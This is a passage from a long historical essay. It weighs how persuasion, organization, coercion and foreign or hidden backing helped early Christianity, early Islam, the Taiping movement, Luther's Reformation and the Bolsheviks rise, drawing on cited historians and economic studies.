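Christians had to persuade people to join, because for nearly three centuries they could not force anyone. The poor might get help from the church, but converts also risked punishment. Most of the persuading probably took place between people who already knew each other, so the growth depended less on great speakers than the stories about the apostles suggest. Organization was probably necessary too. Small house groups with no ties to one another would have found it harder to survive persecution, and an emperor would have had no larger organization to work with.

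Christianity needed outside backing to go from a large minority to the state religion. Christians had earned some of that backing by building an institution worth supporting, but the decision belonged to a few emperors. Coercion played almost no part in Christianity's growth before 312. Later emperors needed it to suppress rival forms of worship, but not to make Christianity the official religion.

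It is harder to judge whether Christians needed an opening. Constantine rose through a civil war that they had not caused, and a hostile victor might have delayed them for generations. But each generation had more than one emperor, so they might have found another patron later. Their earlier growth doesn't seem to have depended on any one crisis, unless Stark is right about the epidemics.

Christianity is better evidence than the Nazis, the Bolsheviks or the Chinese Communists that a movement can gain a mass following mainly by persuasion and organization (premise 1). It is only partial evidence that a movement can gain control of a state that way. It offers little evidence that someone can repeat such a rise on purpose (premise 3), because the first Christians did not set out to win over the Roman government, and many expected the world to end within their lifetimes.

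## How did preaching lead to states in early Islam and the Taiping rebellion?

Muhammad, the founder of Islam, was governing a town about twelve years after he began to preach, whereas Christians preached for almost three centuries before a Roman emperor took up their cause. Within ten years of Muhammad's death in 632, his successors ruled an empire that included Syria, Iraq and Egypt. In nineteenth-century China, Hong Xiuquan, a schoolteacher who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, established a capital at Nanjing ten years after making his first converts. His state, the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, lost the city within weeks of his death in 1864.

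### What the sources can support

Most of what historians know about Muhammad's life comes from Arabic works written more than a century after he died. One of the fullest, by al-Tabari, was written nearly three centuries after his death. In *In God's Path*, Hoyland (2015) therefore gives priority to Christians who wrote during or soon after the conquests, such as the Egyptian bishop John of Nikiu. But these writers recorded almost nothing about Arabia in Muhammad's lifetime, and Choueiri, reviewing the book, points out that Hoyland still needs the Arabic histories to put events in order. The Greek histories are late too. In *Byzantium and the Early Islamic Conquests*, Kaegi (1992) thinks some of their material came from people protecting the reputation of Heraclius, the emperor who lost Syria.

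The Qur'an and an agreement Muhammad made with the people of Medina probably date from his time. According to *Islam in Late Antiquity* (Wakeley, 2020), comparison with non-Islamic sources has confirmed much of the traditional outline, and scholars are now less sympathetic to the most radical doubts about it. The outline below is fairly secure, but the numbers and motives are not.

### From Mecca to Medina

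Muhammad was a merchant from the Quraysh, the tribe that controlled the town of Mecca in western Arabia. Around 610 he began preaching that there was only one God, who would soon judge people. Most Meccans were hostile. The town had no police or courts, so a man's safety depended on relatives who would avenge him. Muhammad's uncle Abu Talib led their clan and protected him, though by most accounts Abu Talib never accepted the new religion. After nearly a decade Muhammad had perhaps one or two hundred followers, some of whom had fled to Ethiopia. Abu Talib died in about 619, and the next head of the clan withdrew its protection.

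Muhammad found refuge because of a feud in Medina, some 200 miles north of Mecca. Two Arab tribes there had been fighting for years, with Jewish tribes allied to both sides, and they needed an outsider to judge their disputes. Pilgrims from Medina met Muhammad near Mecca and converted. In 622 about 75 of them promised to defend him as they would their own families, and he and his Meccan followers moved to Medina.

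The agreement Muhammad made in Medina, which historians call the Constitution of Medina, joined the Meccan emigrants, the Medinan converts and a number of Jewish groups in a single community. Each religious group kept its own practices. Members had to defend one another, contribute to the costs of war and bring their disputes to God and Muhammad. Hoyland describes it as both a mutual defense pact and a war manifesto. It made Muhammad a judge and military leader as well as a preacher, and it gave people who didn't share all his beliefs a reason to cooperate with him.

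Muhammad's followers now raided Meccan caravans. In 624 about 300 of them defeated a much larger Meccan force at Badr, according to the Arabic histories. The Meccans won the next battle, then besieged Medina in 627 but failed to take it. Muhammad expelled two of the town's Jewish tribes, and after the siege his followers killed the men of a third, whom they accused of helping the enemy.

Muhammad won Mecca largely by negotiation. He made a truce with the Meccans in 628, married a daughter of Abu Sufyan, one of their most powerful men, and entered the town in January 630 almost without fighting. (Hoyland thinks Muhammad had already won the Meccans over by 628.) He then gave former enemies such as Abu Sufyan generous gifts and places in the new government. The nearby town of Ta'if soon joined.

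### The prophet who lost

Muhammad died in June 632 without an agreed successor. His companions chose Abu Bakr, an early convert, as the first caliph, or successor. Many tribes stopped paying taxes to Medina or followed prophets of their own, and Abu Bakr sent armies against them. Muslim historians called this the suppression of a revolt. Hoyland suspects that Muhammad had never controlled much beyond western Arabia, in which case Abu Bakr was conquering many of these tribes for the first time. According to the introductory note to the English translation of al-Tabari's *The Conquest of Arabia*, the wars turned a small community in western Arabia into a power that covered the whole peninsula.

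Abu Bakr's strongest opponent was Musaylima, a prophet from Yamama, a farming region in central Arabia. According to Kister's encyclopedia entry *Musaylima*, he, like Muhammad, recited revelations that he said the angel Gabriel had brought him, and he was said to heal the sick. He made alliances between settled people and newly arrived tribes and set up a protected sanctuary for them. He never denied that Muhammad was a prophet but wanted to share the role, and he proposed in a letter that their peoples each have half the earth. Muhammad refused. When another prophet, a woman named Sajah, arrived with an army, Musaylima bought her off with a share of Yamama's crops and recognized her as a partner.

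Musaylima's followers fought hard for him and drove back the first, nomad-led attacks by Abu Bakr's army. The Muslim commander, Khalid ibn al-Walid, then moved the nomads to the rear and put the Meccan emigrants and Medinan converts in front. The Muslims won, and one of them killed Musaylima with a javelin. Some of his believers were still meeting in Iraq years later.

Musaylima had the same opportunity as Muhammad, in an Arabia that no outside power controlled, and used many of the same methods. It is therefore hard to argue that either the opportunity or a claim to revelation was enough to produce Islam. The difference visible in the battle was that the Muslims had a core of men who had fought together for a decade and would hold when others ran. The comparison is limited, though, because the winners wrote the history and because two prophets who both wanted to rule Arabia could not both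 succeed, however skilled they were.

### The conquests

Arab armies beat a Roman force near Gaza in February 634. In 636 they destroyed the main Roman army in the region at the Yarmuk River, south of Damascus, and about a year later they defeated the Persians at Qadisiyya in Iraq. The Persian capital fell soon afterward. Arab armies reached Egypt by 640 and controlled it by 642. The last Persian emperor died a fugitive in 651. Hoyland warns that the troop numbers in the sources are unreliable, and that an army of even 5,000 to 10,000 was substantial for the time.

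The conquerors generally didn't win by converting the people they conquered. Few converted in the first decades, and some Christians fought on the Arab side without changing their religion. Explaining the conquests therefore requires explaining how the leaders in Medina got so many Arabs to fight for them and why two empires could not stop them.

Fred Donner, a historian of early Islam, gave the best-known answer to the question about the Arabs. Donner (1981), in *The Early Islamic Conquests*, argued that the conquests succeeded mainly because the new state had integrated Arabia's tribes, which had previously spent their strength fighting each other. He found that its leaders used several means:

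- **Belief.** Islam taught that there was one God, one law and one community, which gave people a reason to obey a government above their tribe.
- **Booty.** Soldiers shared in what they captured, although this depended on winning.
- **Stipends.** Under the second caliph, Umar, soldiers got regular pay, with more for those who had joined earlier. A rebel would lose it.
- **Land.** The state gave soldiers shares in abandoned estates, which they could keep only if they stayed loyal.
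- **Tribal ties.** Soldiers lived in tribal quarters in the new garrison towns, and a chief could be made to answer for a man who deserted.

Muslim leaders gave chiefs extra rewards. After a defeat in Iraq, Umar needed troops from a chief named Jarir, who agreed to bring his tribe only in return for more than the usual share of booty. Abu Bakr gave his sister in marriage to a former rebel. The leaders also moved nomads into garrison towns, which gave the army more men and left fewer in the desert to rebel.

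Donner's main evidence for the system is that large groups of recently defeated enemies didn't revolt, even when they had weapons and were far from Medina. Medina at first barred the tribes that had fought Abu Bakr from its armies, but it ran short of men, so Umar let them in, though he refused to give their leaders important commands. The absence of revolt is good evidence of integration, but weaker evidence that integration came before the conquests, because the conquests supplied the stipends and land. If the early campaigns had failed, the state would have had much less to offer.

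### How weak were the empires?

Rome and Persia had fought from 603 to 628, and plague had been returning to the region since 542. The Persians lost the war, murdered their emperor and went through a series of rulers until about 632. Hoyland sees the Arab conquests more as a result of the empires' decline than as its cause. Arab tribes were raiding both empires before Muhammad's followers arrived, and each success attracted more raiders. The Turks also invaded Persia's lands in the Caucasus in 629 and destroyed a Persian army, but then fell into a power struggle and left. Hoyland thinks Muhammad's coalition might have been one of many groups taking advantage of the disorder, with better organization and stronger beliefs than the rest.

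Rome was in better condition than Persia, and Kaegi notes that even after the war it had far greater economic resources than the Muslims. But it could not turn those resources into soldiers fast enough. The government had long discouraged civilians from owning weapons, so towns could do little to defend themselves once the army had gone. Heraclius had eighteen years to work out how to beat the Persians, but only about seven to work out how to beat the Arabs before he died in 641. A fight over the succession then distracted the government while it was losing Egypt.

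Many cities surrendered on terms. Homs, in Syria, held out through a winter, hoping that Heraclius would send help. When none came, its people paid 110,000 gold coins and kept their lives, property, churches and laws. Caesarea, the capital of Roman Palestine, refused to surrender, and the Arabs killed most of its 7,000 soldiers when they broke in. In northern Mesopotamia the new rulers left Christians in charge of local government, and in Iran they made separate deals with nobles who wanted to keep their estates. Kaegi adds that towns in the region had made similar deals with the Persians a generation earlier, so surrender is not evidence that people wanted Arab rule.

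Donner accepts that the empires' exhaustion made the conquests easier, but suggests they might have succeeded even against healthy empires. No one can test this, but Kaegi's research supports him on one important point. The Romans usually dealt with Arab enemies by bribing some of them to desert or to fight the others, and this worked much less well against Muslims, because their religion held their leaders together. Any enemy could have exploited the empires' weakness, but one that the Romans could bribe would have gained much less from it.

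The two historians disagree more sharply about motive. Hoyland prefers to call these the "Arab conquests" and argues that fighting for God and fighting for gain were inseparable, since the Qur'an promised booty as well as paradise. Donner (2015), in his review *Robert Hoyland, In God's Path*, replied that the conquerors called themselves "believers", put religious phrases on their first coins and may have expected the world to end soon. He also pointed out that the Germanic peoples who overran the western Roman Empire founded several rival kingdoms and had no shared scripture or religious ruler. This difference suggests that belief helped keep the conquests under one government, whatever made individual soldiers enlist.

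Wakeley combines the two kinds of explanation, calling the rise of Islam "the product of both accident and design". Rome and Persia had spent the sixth century arming and paying nomadic allies, who became used to large campaigns and to leaders from outside their own tribe. Muhammad then brought many such people under his control by building a state in Medina. On this account, the empires had helped create the forces that defeated them.

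### A failed candidate in southern China

Hong Xiuquan was born in 1814 to a farming family near Guangzhou. His family were Hakka, a Chinese minority with their own dialect, and they hoped he would become an official. Nearly all candidates failed the examination for the lowest degree, and Hong failed it four times between 1828 and 1843. After his third failure, in 1837, he fell ill and had visions in which an old man with a golden beard gave him a sword and told him to kill demons. In 1843 he read a Christian tract he had owned for years, and decided that the old man was God and that he himself was God's second son.

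Hong lost his teaching job because of his preaching. His friend Feng Yunshan was the one who first organized the movement. Feng went with him to the poor neighboring province of Guangxi in 1844 and stayed when Hong went home. He worked as a laborer and a teacher among Hakka villagers in the hills, and formed their congregations into the God Worshipping Society. When Hong returned in 1847, some 2,000 people there already revered him, though many had never met him.

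The Society's recruits had practical reasons to join. Hakka villages were fighting longer-settled neighbors over land and water, and the courts tended to favor the neighbors. The government had lost the Opium War to Britain in 1842, and pirates whom the British navy had chased off the coast were robbing people inland. Harvests failed in 1849 and 1850. The Society offered protection and food as well as salvation. Li Xiucheng, later one of its best generals, said after his capture that his family had joined because they were hungry, and that they burned their house when they left.

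In mid-1850 the leaders called their followers together at the village of Jintian. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people came, often as whole families. They pooled their money and goods in a common treasury, which fed everyone, and men and women lived in separate camps. The leaders banned opium, alcohol and gambling, and executed people for serious offenses. The group beat government troops sent to break it up, and in January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Heavenly Kingdom. He now identified the demons of his vision with the Manchus, the people from the northeast whose Qing dynasty had ruled China since 1644.

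Government forces nearly trapped the rebels several times, and Feng died in the fighting in 1852. But the rebels broke out to the north and recruited miners, boatmen and members of secret societies along the way. By the time they captured Nanjing in March 1853, they numbered in the hundreds of thousands. They killed nearly all the Manchus they found there.

### Why the Heavenly Kingdom fell

The new government announced that it would divide all farmland by family size and put any surplus into common storehouses, but it hardly ever did. It needed grain at once, so it mostly collected the usual taxes, often through the usual landlords. Ordinary couples had to live apart until 1855, while Hong and the other leaders kept many wives. Common property and discipline had held the army together on the march, but they worked much less well for governing a region of millions.

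A more serious weakness was that Hong shared his authority as a prophet, which Muhammad had refused to do with Musaylima. In 1848, after the authorities had arrested Feng and while Hong was away trying to free him, a charcoal burner named Yang Xiuqing began going into trances and speaking as God the Father. Hong accepted that the voice was real, perhaps because it kept the group together. Yang became an excellent military organizer, but when he spoke as God he could also give Hong orders, and he once sentenced him to a beating.

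In 1856 Yang demanded a title equal to Hong's. Another leader, Wei Changhui, killed Yang, apparently with Hong's approval, and then killed perhaps 20,000 of Yang's followers and their families. Hong had Wei executed two months later. Shi Dakai, the most capable remaining leader, left in 1857 with a large part of the army and never came back.

The Qing had meanwhile found a better way to raise troops against the Taiping. Their regular army was badly paid and badly led, so the court had asked officials to raise forces in their home provinces. Zeng Guofan, a scholar from Hunan, had his officers choose men they knew personally from their own districts and promised them much higher pay than regular soldiers got. He paid for this partly with new taxes on trade. He also appealed to educated people who were horrified that the rebels smashed Confucian temples and condemned ancestor worship. The Taiping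 gave China's elites strong reasons to fight them, whereas the Arab conquerors had usually let local elites keep their religion and much of their authority.

The Qing also had foreign help. Some missionaries had hoped for a Christian China, but Hong's claim to be God's son put most of them off. Britain and France had just forced a favorable treaty on the Qing and wanted to protect that treaty and their trade. Their troops helped defend Shanghai in 1860 and 1862, and Western officers led a small Chinese force with modern guns. This help kept a rich port and its customs revenue out of rebel hands and probably shortened the war, but Zeng's troops did most of the fighting and took Nanjing themselves in July 1864. Hong had died there some weeks earlier, during the siege.

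Historians usually estimate that 20 to 30 million people died in the Taiping war, most of them from hunger and disease. No one counted the dead, and the estimates depend on poor population records from before and after the war, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

### The two movements compared

| Input | Early Islam | Taiping |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Necessary: it won Muhammad his core followers and the invitation to Medina | Necessary: it united scattered villagers behind a man many had never met |
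| Organization | Necessary, and strong enough to survive the founder's death | Necessary for the rise, but badly damaged in 1856 |
| Coercion | Little used before 622, necessary afterward | Necessary from 1850 |
| Outside backing | Clan protection in Mecca was probably necessary | Little for the rebels, a good deal for their enemies |
| Opening | A feud in Medina, then two exhausted empires | Local feuds, bad harvests and a weakened government |

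Muhammad's rise within Arabia fits premise 1, a rise mainly by persuasion and organization, better than the rise of the Nazis, the Bolsheviks or the Chinese Communists. He needed force, but he had recruited most of his soldiers through preaching and alliances. A local feud gave him his opening in Medina, a much smaller piece of luck than a world war or a depression. The conquests outside Arabia fit the premise less well because they probably depended on a war between Rome and Persia that the Muslims had no part in starting.

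Up to 1853, the Taiping fit the pattern of rising through persuasion and organization about as well as the Bolsheviks did. Preaching and organization gave Hong an army, though hunger and feuds drove many people into it. But keeping a state required leaders who could share power without killing each other, and terms that former opponents could accept. The caliphs met both conditions for about two decades, until rivals within their own elite went to war in 656.

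Neither case supports premise 3, which requires that someone can bring about such a rise on purpose. Hoyland doubts that Muhammad intended world conquest from the start, since the Qur'an describes a message for Mecca and the people around it. Hong spent his early career trying to join the government he later fought, and he preached for years before he had an army or a plan to use one.

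## Did printing carry Luther's Reformation?

Unlike Muhammad and Hong Xiuquan, who came to govern the people they had converted, Martin Luther never governed anyone, but his writings split the western Church and led to new laws across much of Germany. In 1517 he was a 33-year-old friar who taught theology in Wittenberg, a small town in Saxony. That October he issued his Ninety-Five Theses against indulgences, certificates promising relief from punishment for sin, which the Church gave in return for donations. He wrote the theses in Latin for scholars and churchmen, but printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel soon published them.

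The historian Bernd Moeller summed up a common view as "No printing, no Reformation." The obvious objection is that most people couldn't read. Literacy was perhaps 30 percent even in the cities, and probably less than 10 percent in the whole population.

### Why printers wanted Luther

The historian Andrew Pettegree explains in *Print and the Reformation* that printing was still a precarious business when Luther appeared. Early printers had printed too many copies of the same Latin books, and most went bankrupt. The survivors depended on orders from governments and the Church. Indulgence certificates were among the best orders because they took a single sheet, printed on one side, and the customer paid cash.

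Luther gave printers something else to sell. In the three years after the theses he published 65 works, about half of them under eight pages long and many in German. A printer could reprint such a pamphlet at little expense and have it on sale within two days of getting a copy, and no copyright law prevented this. By April 1521 there were 615 editions of Luther's works, and by the end of that year he had more in print than any other author ever had.

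Printers didn't have to agree with Luther to print his books. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig had printed the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that Luther attacked, and in 1518 he printed the first Catholic reply to Luther. A year later he sent his son to Wittenberg with better type to print Luther's books. The painter Lucas Cranach then designed title pages that made Luther's name and the word "Wittenberg" easy to spot on a bookseller's stall. Pettegree calls the result "brand Luther", and printers in other cities copied the look. Wittenberg's presses produced about eight books a year before 1517 and averaged ninety a year from then until Luther's death in 1546.

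Luther therefore reached readers all over Germany without paying for or organizing it. People who couldn't read heard the pamphlets read aloud, or heard their arguments from a preacher who had read them.

### Did towns with a press convert more often?

*Printing and Protestants*, by the economist Jared Rubin (2014), compared cities with and without a press by 1500. In the raw figures, cities with a press were no more likely to become Protestant. But this simple comparison could hide an effect of printing, because printers had settled in large towns, university towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was a good customer and had the most influence.

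Rubin's solution was to use each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had invented his press around 1450. The first printers had mostly worked with Gutenberg and kept the method of casting metal type secret, so the technology spread outward from Mainz. Distance from Mainz therefore helps to predict which cities had a press. If it affected a city's religion in no other way, any link between that distance and conversion must come from printing. In the 2012 version of the study, Rubin reported these increases in the chance that a city with a press was Protestant:

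| Year | Adjusting for the type of city | Also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9 points | 44 points |
| 1600 | 11 points | 29 points |

The published article gives at least 29 points by 1600. Both sets of estimates account for a city's size, its distance from Wittenberg and whether it had a bishop or a university, among other things. The gap between the two columns shows how much the result depends on the assumption about Mainz. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop or governed itself, which gives the assumption some support. But Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, argues that the method has historical and statistical drawbacks, and nobody can check every way cities near Mainz differed from the rest. The study is fair evidence that printing helped, but the 52 points are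 not a reliable measure of how much.

In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) studied whether the number of printers in a city mattered, using the wording of some 108,000 publications to measure how Protestant or Catholic each city's output was. Across more than 190 cities and towns, one additional printing firm just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content. A printer with steady orders from the city council had good reason to avoid trouble, while his competitors needed something different to sell.

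Lively, open-minded cities might have attracted both more printers and more Protestants, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at changes in competition among printers caused by the deaths of master printers. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with a city's openness to new ideas, and the result held. The deaths are a more convincing source of chance variation than distance from Mainz. Dittmar and Seabold also found that competition strongly predicted which cities under a local lord later wrote the Reformation into law. The relationship was fairly weak in the free cities, which largely ran their own affairs.

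### Letters, visits and students

Pamphlets spread widely, but cities a few miles apart responded to them differently. Überlingen and Konstanz, on opposite sides of Lake Constance, were both self-governing towns of 3,000 to 4,000 people, and neither had a press in 1500. Überlingen burned Luther's books in 1521, arrested Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic. Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg after 1517. One of the students, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a group of reformers and won a seat on the city council. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527.

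Kim and Pfaff (2012), in *Structure and Dynamics of Religious Insurgency*, drew attention to the students whom Luther trained and urged to go home and preach. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*, used data on 300 cities to test whether the Reformation spread through these students and through the letters Luther sent and the visits he made before 1523. Of the cities with at least one of these ties to Luther, 36 percent were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6 percent of the others.

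Much of that gap reflects other differences between the cities that had ties to Luther and those that did not. After adjusting for printing, size, universities, bishops, location and other differences, Becker and colleagues found that a visit from Luther was associated with an increase of about 19 percentage points in a city's chance of conversion, a letter with 14 and students with 10. The estimate for letters became too uncertain to rely on once they also adjusted for a city's position on the trade routes. The best evidence that Luther's teaching mattered comes from the dates of enrollment. Students who went to Wittenberg between 1512 and 1516, before he attacked indulgences, made no difference to whether their hometowns converted. If the link came only from the type of town that sent students to Wittenberg, it should appear for the earlier students too.

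They then simulated the spread of the Reformation among 328 cities, 68 of which had actually adopted it by 1530. Each run started with seven Protestant cities in and around Wittenberg.

- **Trade routes only.** A city converted once two of its trading neighbors had. No city beyond the first seven ever did.
- **Luther's ties only.** Each city with a tie to Luther had a 32 percent chance of converting. About 42 cities ended up Protestant.
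- **Both together.** About 68 did.

The researchers chose 32 percent because it gave the right total, so the match proves little. The simulation also makes Luther look more indispensable than he was, because the version without him has no other reformers in it. Burnett (2022) points out that a reform movement associated with the scholar Erasmus had grown up along the upper Rhine before Luther became known. Huldrych Zwingli was also leading his own reformation in Zurich, and his ideas spread to southern German cities, including Konstanz. The simulation does show how a few ties to distant cities could have carried the movement out of a corner of Saxony.

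### Hus and Luther

A century before Luther, the Prague preacher Jan Hus had also attacked indulgences and the authority of the pope. In 1414 he went to a church council in Konstanz with a promise of safe conduct from the German king, Sigismund. The council condemned him as a heretic, Sigismund did not save him, and he died at the stake in July 1415. The Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* attributes the limited spread of his writings to the lack of printing, and quotes the sixteenth-century writer John Foxe, who believed that the pope could silence Hus but never the press.

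Foxe oversimplified the comparison. Without printing, Hus's followers took over much of Bohemia after his death, defeated several crusades and won a settlement in 1436 that let them keep their own form of communion. They had much less success outside Bohemia, where printing might have helped, but so might writing in a more widely read language. Hus had neither a press nor a reliable protector, so we can't tell from his death which of the two saved Luther.

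The Low Countries are a better test, because they had presses but no friendly ruler. Antwerp, a major printing center, and several neighboring cities had personal ties to Luther. But the Habsburgs ruled the region, and their officials censored Lutheran books and arrested preachers, executing some of them. None of these cities adopted the early Reformation.

### The elector, the emperor and the Ottomans

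Luther's protector was Frederick the Wise, the elector of Saxony and one of the seven princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. Pettegree told Tony Reinke in an interview that a division of the family's lands had left Leipzig to Frederick's cousin, and that having a university was important to a prince of Frederick's rank. Frederick had founded one in Wittenberg, and Luther was now its most famous professor. Luther also worked hard to keep Frederick's support. He sent about 44 percent of his letters up to 1522 to George Spalatin, Frederick's secretary, who steered the cautious elector toward protecting him.

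In 1518 and 1519 the pope held back from pressing the case against Luther, partly because an imperial election was coming and he wanted Frederick's cooperation. The new emperor, Charles V, outlawed Luther in 1521 and offered a reward for his capture. Frederick hid him in the Wartburg castle for ten months.

Charles couldn't simply impose his will on Germany, where princes and cities ran most of their own affairs. He was also fighting France, and the Ottomans crushed the Hungarian army in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. He and his brother Ferdinand needed money and troops from the princes, including Lutheran ones, so they repeatedly put off enforcing the ban. Charles went to war with the Protestant princes in 1546, the year Luther died. He won but couldn't restore Catholic worship across Protestant Germany, though the Habsburgs did take away Konstanz's independence and make it Catholic again.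 In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories.

### Who decided what became law?

In many cities, ordinary residents demanded reform before their rulers wanted it. Guild members and lesser merchants, who had little say in government, organized marches and pressed the city council to appoint reforming preachers. Princes had little to do with these early campaigns. Only the council could turn the demands into law. Councils that gave in or agreed abolished the clergy's privileges, took over church property and passed new rules on worship, schools and poor relief. Of the 65 cities directly under the emperor, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

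Governments also stood to gain from the Reformation. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman found in *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018) that secular rulers acquired enormous wealth from the monasteries they closed. From the late 1520s, Lutheran princes took over supervision of the churches in their lands from the bishops.

Luther could sometimes direct events close to home. While he was at the Wartburg, crowds in Wittenberg pushed through changes faster than the council or the elector wanted. He came back in March 1522, preached for a week and got many of the changes reversed. He had much less control over people who knew him only from print. He and Zwingli met in 1529 to settle their differences, but they could not agree about what happens to the bread and wine in communion, and their churches stayed apart.

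The Peasants' War showed this most clearly. In early 1525 rebels in southern Germany drew up the Twelve Articles, which used the Bible to demand an end to serfdom and the right of villages to choose their own pastors. Printers reissued the articles about 25 times within a few months, as they had Luther's writings. Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who had once supported Luther, led rebels in central Germany. Luther told the peasants that the gospel gave them no right to revolt and urged the lords to make peace, but neither side took his advice. In May he published a furious pamphlet telling the lords to kill the rebels. The lords were already doing so, and perhaps 100,000 people had died by the end.

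### What the movement needed

Luther had to rely on persuasion because he could neither pay nor force anyone to follow him. Printing probably made his persuasion much more effective, but so did the students and correspondents who took up his cause in their own cities. Organization mattered less than in the other cases. Luther managed without a party, a treasury or the power to give orders because printers spread his writings for profit and existing governments set up the new churches.

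Luther also needed outside backing. Without Frederick's protection he would probably have been executed, as Hus was. Other reformers might have carried on, but they would have needed protectors too. Wars with France and the Ottomans also kept Emperor Charles V from attacking in the 1520s. If he had been free to do so, the movement might well have lost most of its territory. Luther used no coercion himself, but Protestant governments needed it to end Catholic worship and defend themselves.

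The Reformation is therefore good evidence that one writer with few resources can win a mass following in about ten years, mainly by persuasion. It only weakly supports premise 1 as a claim about ruling states, because the princes and councils who governed before Luther kept governing, and many gained power and property.

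## How much hidden money and foreign backing did these movements have?

Luther could leave the cost of spreading his message to printers, but a political party has to pay for its own offices, newspapers and full-time organizers, so a party that seems to have started with nothing may have had a hidden patron. Opponents said that the Bolsheviks depended on money from Germany, the Nazis on money from big business and the Chinese Communists on money from Moscow. They were right about the Chinese party's early years and mostly wrong about the Nazis before 1933. The evidence on the Bolsheviks is still incomplete.

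### Robberies, a train and German marks

Before the First World War, the Bolsheviks got some of their money by robbery. In February 1906 Latvian revolutionaries stole 170,743 rubles for them from a branch of the Russian State Bank in Helsinki. In June 1907 a Bolshevik gang attacked a bank coach in Tiflis, now Tbilisi, and escaped with 241,000 rubles, leaving about forty people dead. The party had trouble exchanging the stolen 500-ruble notes. It gave twenty of them to Yakov Zhitomirsky, a trusted member abroad who was secretly a police agent, and he passed them to the police. The robberies brought in large sums for an underground party, but the money didn't stop the party's decline after 1907.

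In 1915 Germany, which was at war with Russia, began funding revolution there. Alexander Helphand, a wealthy Russian-born socialist known as Parvus, gave the German Foreign Office a 23-page plan for overthrowing the tsar. A month later the Treasury approved 2 million marks for revolutionary propaganda, according to DW's *Germany's role in the Russian Revolution* (2017). Parvus had contacts in several revolutionary groups, and nobody has established how much of this money, if any, reached the Bolsheviks.

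Germany's best-documented help to Lenin was letting him cross its territory by train. On April 9, 1917 (March 27 in the Russian calendar), Lenin and 31 other exiles left Zurich for Petrograd by way of Germany, whose government hoped they would undermine the Russian war effort. The Menshevik leader Yuly Martov took the same route about a month later. If Germany had refused passage, Lenin would have needed help from Britain or France, which had good reason to keep him out of Russia.

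The case for German cash rests largely on a message that Germany's foreign minister, Richard von Kühlmann, sent for the Kaiser on December 3, 1917, a few weeks after the Bolsheviks took power. In the text The Spectator (1956) printed, Kühlmann wrote that the Bolsheviks could build up their newspaper, *Pravda*, and widen their narrow base only after receiving "a steady flow of funds through various channels and under varying labels". He had a motive to exaggerate, since he was claiming credit for a revolution that was about to take Russia out of the war, and he had been foreign minister only since August. But he had made a similar claim on September 29, before the Bolsheviks won. *Shock for Imperialists* (Pearce, 1958) quotes that earlier message and describes some of the help Germany gave, such as buying Bolshevik publications in Stockholm through its agents to distribute at the front and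 smuggling a pamphlet into Russia on rice paper. Some of Kühlmann's "support" therefore went into spreading Bolshevik writings rather than into the party's accounts.

### What the telegrams can settle

In July 1917 the Provisional Government accused Lenin of taking German money. Its main evidence was 66 telegrams between Petrograd and Stockholm, where the Bolshevik Yakov Fürstenberg managed a trading company that Parvus had founded. Evgeniia Sumenson handled the company's sales in Petrograd. The government believed that the messages about goods and payments were a cover for subsidies.

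Lyandres (1995), in *The Bolsheviks' "German Gold" Revisited*, examined all 66 telegrams. The payments they mention, of up to 100,000 rubles, all went from Petrograd to Stockholm. Some readers had interpreted a message that Nestlé was sending no flour as a coded request for money, but Lyandres found that the company involved did import Nestlé's flour. The government's own investigators had also checked foreign transfers into Russia from late 1914 to July 1917 and found no German subsidy.

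Lyandres found proof of one German gift to the Bolsheviks before October 1917. That summer Carl Moor, a Swiss socialist and German agent, gave their Stockholm office a sum then worth 230,000 marks. The office spent it on an international antiwar conference, and none of it reached the party in Petrograd. Germany may have given more, since its records show that the Foreign Ministry set aside substantial funds for Bolshevik antiwar work in 1917, and couriers could have carried them.

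The historian Sean McMeekin made the opposite case in *The Russian Revolution* (2017). He relies on two memoirs in the passage quoted in North's *Professor Sean McMeekin and the construction of a historical lie* (2017). A counterintelligence officer claims in one that Sumenson confessed to passing money to a Bolshevik lawyer, and Kerensky recalls in the other that documents recorded a withdrawal of 750,000 rubles from her bank account. North writes for a Trotskyist website and is openly hostile to McMeekin, but he makes one solid point about McMeekin's use of Lyandres. McMeekin cites Lyandres for the view that the matter had to remain obscure without more Russian records, whereas Lyandres had concluded that the telegrams gave the government no case at all. Lyandres told the website in 2017 that he had seen nothing to change his mind.

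McMeekin's suspicion could still be right, because a trading company can move money without sending any across a border. Germany could have paid for the goods, and Sumenson could have given the party part of the proceeds and sent the rest to Stockholm. The telegrams would not show the party's share. But the investigators judged her dealings purely commercial, and someone who handled a company's sales could be expected to make a large withdrawal.

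A commenter in the forum thread *Was Lenin a German Agent?* (el psy congroo, 2017) reports that McMeekin puts the price of *Pravda*'s printing press at 250,000 rubles. According to Cliff's biography of Lenin, which the commenter also quotes, *Pravda* collected 75,334 rubles for the press in the nine days after an April appeal, and workers and soldiers had given 140,000 by the party congress in late July. Donations would have covered more than half of the price, and the rest did not necessarily come from Germany. A smaller paper cost much less to start. Bolshevik groups at the Kronstadt naval base had raised at most 4,000 rubles when they hired a private press in March, and they printed 5,000 to 10,000 copies a day.

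The highest estimates of German aid don't separate money sent before October from money sent after it. In 1921 the German socialist Eduard Bernstein put the total at more than 50 million gold marks. In 1958 the N.Z. Press Association reported the scholar Stefan Possony's estimate of 12 to 15 million dollars, about the same amount at the prewar exchange rate. But within days of the October rising, the German Treasury approved 15 million marks for use in Russia, and it approved another 40 million the following June. Those sums may have helped the Bolsheviks stay in power, but they came too late to explain how the Bolsheviks took it.

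### Who paid for the Nazi Party?

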